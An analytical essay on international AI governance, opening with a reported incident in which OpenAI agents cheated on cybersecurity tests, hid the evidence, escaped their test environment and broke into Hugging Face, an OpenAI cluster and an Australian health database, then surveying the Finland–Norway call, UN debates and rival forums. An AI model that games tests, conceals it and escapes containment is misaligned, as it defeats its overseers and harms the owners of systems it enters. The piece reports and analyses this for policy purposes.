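On 21 September, the day Finland and Norway launched the call, the UN's scientific panel on AI released a brief about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. Between May and July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal OpenAI software tool not meant for this, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. Some hid their attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and others "sacrificed" themselves to benefit the group. The agents also got into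 one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Nobody had told the agents to cheat, but according to the UN panel quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, they pursued cheating as a shared goal and went to great lengths to hide the evidence. They escaped from the test environment to reach the internet as a step towards that goal, which led them into other people's systems. The panel contrasts this with an ordinary mistake, which developers can often fix by making a system more competent. If a system is working towards the wrong goal, better planning may make it more effective at reaching that goal.

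Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that all three have now come together in a real system. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for severe cases, and OpenAI's agents came much closer to meeting the panel's broader definition.

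The panel says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, thinks recent incidents of this kind are mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. A better-sealed test environment might well have stopped these agents, but the panel leaves open whether one would contain agents that understand their safeguards and plan around them. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

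### Three requests and 22 names

The text of the call mentions neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, but it refers to AI systems that got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It doesn't use the terms AGI or superintelligence. The signatories make three requests, in the official version published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
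- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

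The first request would not have prevented the incident that prompted it, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any deployment. Requiring more tests could even create more opportunities for escape unless somebody also checks how developers contain their models. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted developers to begin by isolating advanced models from outside networks, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), a report on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.

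Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and seal equipment. AI inspectors would have to verify what happens inside data centres, where a model can be copied in minutes, and engineers are still developing ways to verify this.

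Signing the call commits a government to very little. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it isn't binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. It also doesn't ask anyone to pause. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the leaders' appeals that week but wanted enforceable measures. His *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists measures including licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to systems that improve themselves recursively. The headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* describes a separate appeal that goes further than the leaders did.

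Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries, while Aguirre wrote of 22. The call stayed open to new signatures.

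Seven of the 20 countries on the official list are outside the West: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and, arguably, Türkiye, which belongs to NATO. Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, and the other four through their president or prime minister. No Latin American or South Asian country is on the list. China, India, Japan, the United States, Britain and France had not signed by 22 September, so the signatories could not by themselves impose tests on most of the leading laboratories.

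The seven also stood to gain different things. Singapore already organises research on AI safety and tests AI systems, and could do more of both under the second request. Kenya and South Africa lack the trained staff and equipment to evaluate a frontier model, so they would receive help. Because the text provides for some control and some access, their signatures don't show that they put control first.

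### What governments said in New York

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from 5 statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The increase shows how quickly AI became a subject for foreign ministers. The count includes any mention of AI, whether about chatbots in schools or runaway agents, so it doesn't show how many governments fear losing control of AI.

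Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who presided over the debate, said that many speakers had treated AI as a matter of governance: who designs it, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*). The last two questions cover loss of control, but they also cover harms such as biased loan decisions and call centre closures.

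On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Speakers at a debate on AI a year earlier had warned that misusing or weaponizing AI could threaten humanity, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. This time France, which held the presidency, invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak. The same day, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

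The table sorts what four governments said in the two debates.

| | On keeping AI under control | On access and a say in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Nothing specific in the remarks quoted | Developing countries must not be mere users of others' technology or recipients of others' standards |
| Belize | Badly governed AI can expose critical systems | It can also leave developing countries dependent on technology and rules from elsewhere |
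| China | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders | Open-source AI for everyone, and no exclusive technology blocs |
| Russia | Human control comes first, but each country should decide how to ensure it | Talks between governments, based on consensus |

The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, used a Security Council meeting on frontier risks to warn against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades, which is fairly good evidence of her government's priorities. India's foreign minister had likewise told the General Assembly that countries have a right to their own models. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, came closer to connecting frontier risks with economic concerns. A country that depends on foreign systems for its electricity or payments is exposed if those systems fail, whether or not an AI agent caused the failure.

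China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for regulation and emergency response, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). His request was close to what Xi Jinping had said in Shanghai in July. Fu also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. Much of that speech was aimed at American efforts to keep other countries from using Chinese technology.

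Russia's position would rule out most of what the call's signatories want, although it looks like support for human control. Russia's deputy ambassador said that countries should decide on controls nationally, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). An institution that verifies what laboratories do would need countries to accept outside controls. If dialogue must also rest on consensus, any one country could block the creation of such an institution.

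The United States refused more bluntly. Michael Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures, and President Donald Trump mocked the idea that AI would kill everyone. China resents American export controls but wants international rules, which the United States rejects. Developing countries asking for a role in making those rules may find that the United States, the most important country, won't take part.

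### The UN's panel and dialogue

For now, the UN can mainly offer these governments information and a place to talk. In September 2024, an advisory body to the secretary-general recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The General Assembly agreed on the terms for both in August 2025. South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, reports in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions.

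The panel works somewhat like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its members serve for three years, review existing research and publish annual reports, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects. UN officials neither direct the science nor approve the findings. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. That exclusion leaves a large gap for countries such as Sudan, where AI weapons are the more immediate problem.

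A free and reasonably neutral summary of the evidence is useful to a government that can't afford its own experts. The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 1 July 2026, covered both sides of the argument in New York. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reported that the panel found no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In the UN's announcement of the report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, drew attention to another finding, that the benefits of AI go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

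Governments are supposed to discuss these findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and the dialogue cannot regulate either. The South Centre's list of the dialogue's agreed topics includes safe systems, human oversight, human rights, capacity-building and open-source software, but not AGI. The first meeting drew more than 150 written submissions. According to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, the secretary-general's priorities identified at the closing session were transparency, child safety and practical governance.

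The dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, about eight months after the brief on OpenAI's agents. That is quick for the UN, but several new generations of AI models can appear in eight months, so an incident channel or a group of institutes that talk every week would be better able to handle an emergency.

The UN's most concrete answer to demands for access is a proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which António Guterres requested during the Delhi summit. It would use voluntary contributions to provide every country with at least a minimum of skills, data and affordable computing power. Divided equally among the 130 or so countries that Abungu and colleagues count as the Global South, the fund would give each about $23 million, which is enough to train many officials and rent a useful amount of computing power but not to build a frontier model.

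### A report that did name AGI

A smaller group had already asked the UN to address AGI specifically. In 2025 an expert panel wrote *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents. Jerome Glenn, the American futurist whose proposals Abeyagoonasekera adopted, led the panel. Its members came from Brazil, China, Costa Rica and South Korea as well as Europe and North America, and included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan.

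They wanted the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and consider four measures. A global observatory would watch for signs that AGI was close and warn governments. An international certification system would set good practice for making AGI secure. A framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details for later, would commit countries to cooperate. The UN would study whether it needed an agency for AGI.

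The report shows that experts from several regions could agree on a fairly ambitious plan, but former presidents of the Assembly cannot commit their countries to it. *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) describes some progress that autumn. The Council discussed how to carry out the recommendations and, over dinner with the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, whether to give the UN's scientific panel a working group on AGI. Glenn expected briefings for UN members that would lead to the special session. He was writing about the reception of his own proposals, so his account is weak evidence of how many governments shared the enthusiasm.

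A year later, Finland and Norway's call included a cautious version of the same idea. Its signatories also want an institution, and warnings when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. They avoided an argument over the definition of AGI by referring to capabilities instead, but someone will still have to choose the thresholds.

### Rival forums

China established the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai around the time of the World AI Conference in July 2026, giving governments another forum. It had already been courting developing countries on AI. In September 2024, it hosted a high-level UN meeting with Zambia on building AI capacity, according to Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese media and diplomacy.

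Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes the organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get the Global South to adopt Chinese AI. Schaefer finds the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at such institutions, because developing countries can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they didn't write. But Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries sign up before concluding that it is gaining traction. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, says China's promises of equality are in tension with its growing power and political preferences.

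Joining the organisation would probably do more to improve a country's access to AI than its control over it. The country might get training, cheaper models and help with data centres. It would also have some protection if the United States cut off access, though it could end up depending on China instead. It is much less clear whether the organisation will also examine frontier models for signs that they resist oversight. China's standards writers now take that danger seriously at home, and the organisation would be a good place for them to share what they learn.

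BRICS is a looser grouping, whose members the South Centre lists as Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, their leaders adopted a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role and emphasised the needs of the Global South. They met again in India in September 2026, at a summit Guterres attended, according to The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists*.

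South Africa and the Emirates then signed the call at its launch, but the other nine did not, and Russia told the Security Council that controls were a national matter. These countries all want more access to AI, so they can easily write a joint statement about it. But they have no common position on who should inspect laboratories. The question matters particularly to China, which has frontier laboratories, and India, which wants them.

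The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, is more technical. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya, the only African founding member and by far the poorest, has taken part in the network's joint tests, which included tests in Swahili.

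An institute can test a chatbot in Swahili with ordinary access to the model, but to find out whether an unreleased model hides its abilities from evaluators, it needs the cooperation of the developer and apparently of the developer's government. Until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. If a close ally with one of the world's best testing teams could be denied early access, Kenya can't count on getting it. Kenya may do better to ask institutes that do have access to promise to share their results.

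### Does equal access conflict with limits?

A government that demands "access" may want permission to use foreign models, help in testing them, a vote on the rules, or the means to build its own. Only some of these conflict with limits on dangerous systems. Help with testing makes limits easier to enforce, because more people can spot a faulty model. A vote might delay the rules, but countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to write, as Wagner's complaint about imported standards suggests.

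Depending on their design, limits on development can narrow the gap between countries or preserve it. If the leading laboratory trains its models with 100 units of computing power and an Indian one uses 5, a worldwide cap of 100 would stop the leader from going further and let the Indian laboratory grow twentyfold. If governments instead let laboratories already above 10 continue and barred all others from exceeding it, the Indian laboratory could only double its computing power while the leader kept expanding. India would have good reason to reject the second rule, even if its proponents were sincere about safety.

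The first rule also has a drawback, because it would eventually allow many laboratories to reach 100, and an agent could escape from a test at any of them. Equal treatment is therefore safest when the cap is low enough that nobody below it can build something catastrophic, but the leading companies would fight hardest against a cap that low.

The conflict is hardest to avoid with open-weight models. They protect a country from having its access cut off from abroad, which is partly why China's call for open-source AI is popular. But once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. Schaefer notes that the risks of release grow as models become more powerful. In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its own open models, though it is unclear whether the motive is safety or preventing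 know-how from leaking.

The developer of a hosted model can fix or withdraw it if it is faulty, but can also cut customers off. It is therefore difficult to see how a country could have a model that others can shut down in an emergency but that nobody can take away.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the existing nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Those powers have not disarmed. India refused to sign because the treaty let five countries keep their weapons. A treaty that let a few companies keep training frontier AI models while everyone else promised not to would invite the same objection.

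Part of the nuclear system might still be worth copying. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, one of the call's signatories. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy reactor fuel from the reserve, so it has less need to enrich its own uranium, a process that can also produce material for bombs. The AI equivalent would be a guaranteed service, run from several countries, that no single government could switch off except on safety grounds agreed in advance. Poorer countries could then accept limits on the release of the most dangerous model weights without giving Washington or Beijing the power to cut off AI their hospitals depend on. But the service would need models from American or Chinese companies, and so the consent of at least one of the two governments.
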